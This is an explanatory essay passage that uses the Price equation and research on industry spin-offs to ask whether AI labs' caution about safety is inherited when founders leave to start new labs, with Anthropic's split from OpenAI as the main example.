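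When labs reproduce by splitting, selection can change the next generation only if new labs resemble the ones they came from. Suppose a fraction b of any difference between parent labs reappears between their daughter labs. Selection then changes the new labs' average commitment by b × Cov(Yᵢ, Zᵢ)/Y, where Yᵢ is again the number of new labs that come from lab i and Zᵢ is that lab's average commitment. If b is 0, cautious labs could produce twice as many daughters as careless ones without making the next generation any more cautious.

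Companies do inherit some practices from the firms where their founders used to work. In a 2005 paper, the sociologist Damon Phillips studied Silicon Valley law firms between 1946 and 1996. Founders from firms that had long had women in leading positions were more likely to promote women, while those from firms that had kept women in junior roles were less likely to. The founders had apparently carried over their old firms' habits, including some they may never have thought about.

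When a split begins with a disagreement, the founders leave to do something the parent wouldn't. In *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2010), Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson theorise that people inside a company judge its best strategy differently, and that those who can't persuade the others leave once the disagreement is serious enough to justify the cost of starting a new company. Spin-offs made up 145 of the 725 entrants in Klepper's data on American car makers, and those from leading companies survived unusually long.

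A spin-off of this kind should resemble its parent in most respects but differ on the point in dispute. Anthropic fits this description because its founders kept OpenAI's belief in ever larger models but rejected its handling of safety. The skills that made OpenAI successful were therefore easier to inherit than its attitude to risk. If later splits follow the same pattern, a cautious lab may lose people who find it too slow, and the labs they start could be less cautious than their parent and so do little to spread its caution.

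Researchers could test this by repeating Phillips's study with AI labs, comparing those founded by former Anthropic staff with those founded by people from elsewhere. They would have to measure caution by what the new labs gave up for it, since a founder from Anthropic may have learned its vocabulary without sharing its priorities. They would also need to decide which lab counts as the parent. Many founders have worked at several labs, and a team drawn from three of them has no single set of habits to inherit.
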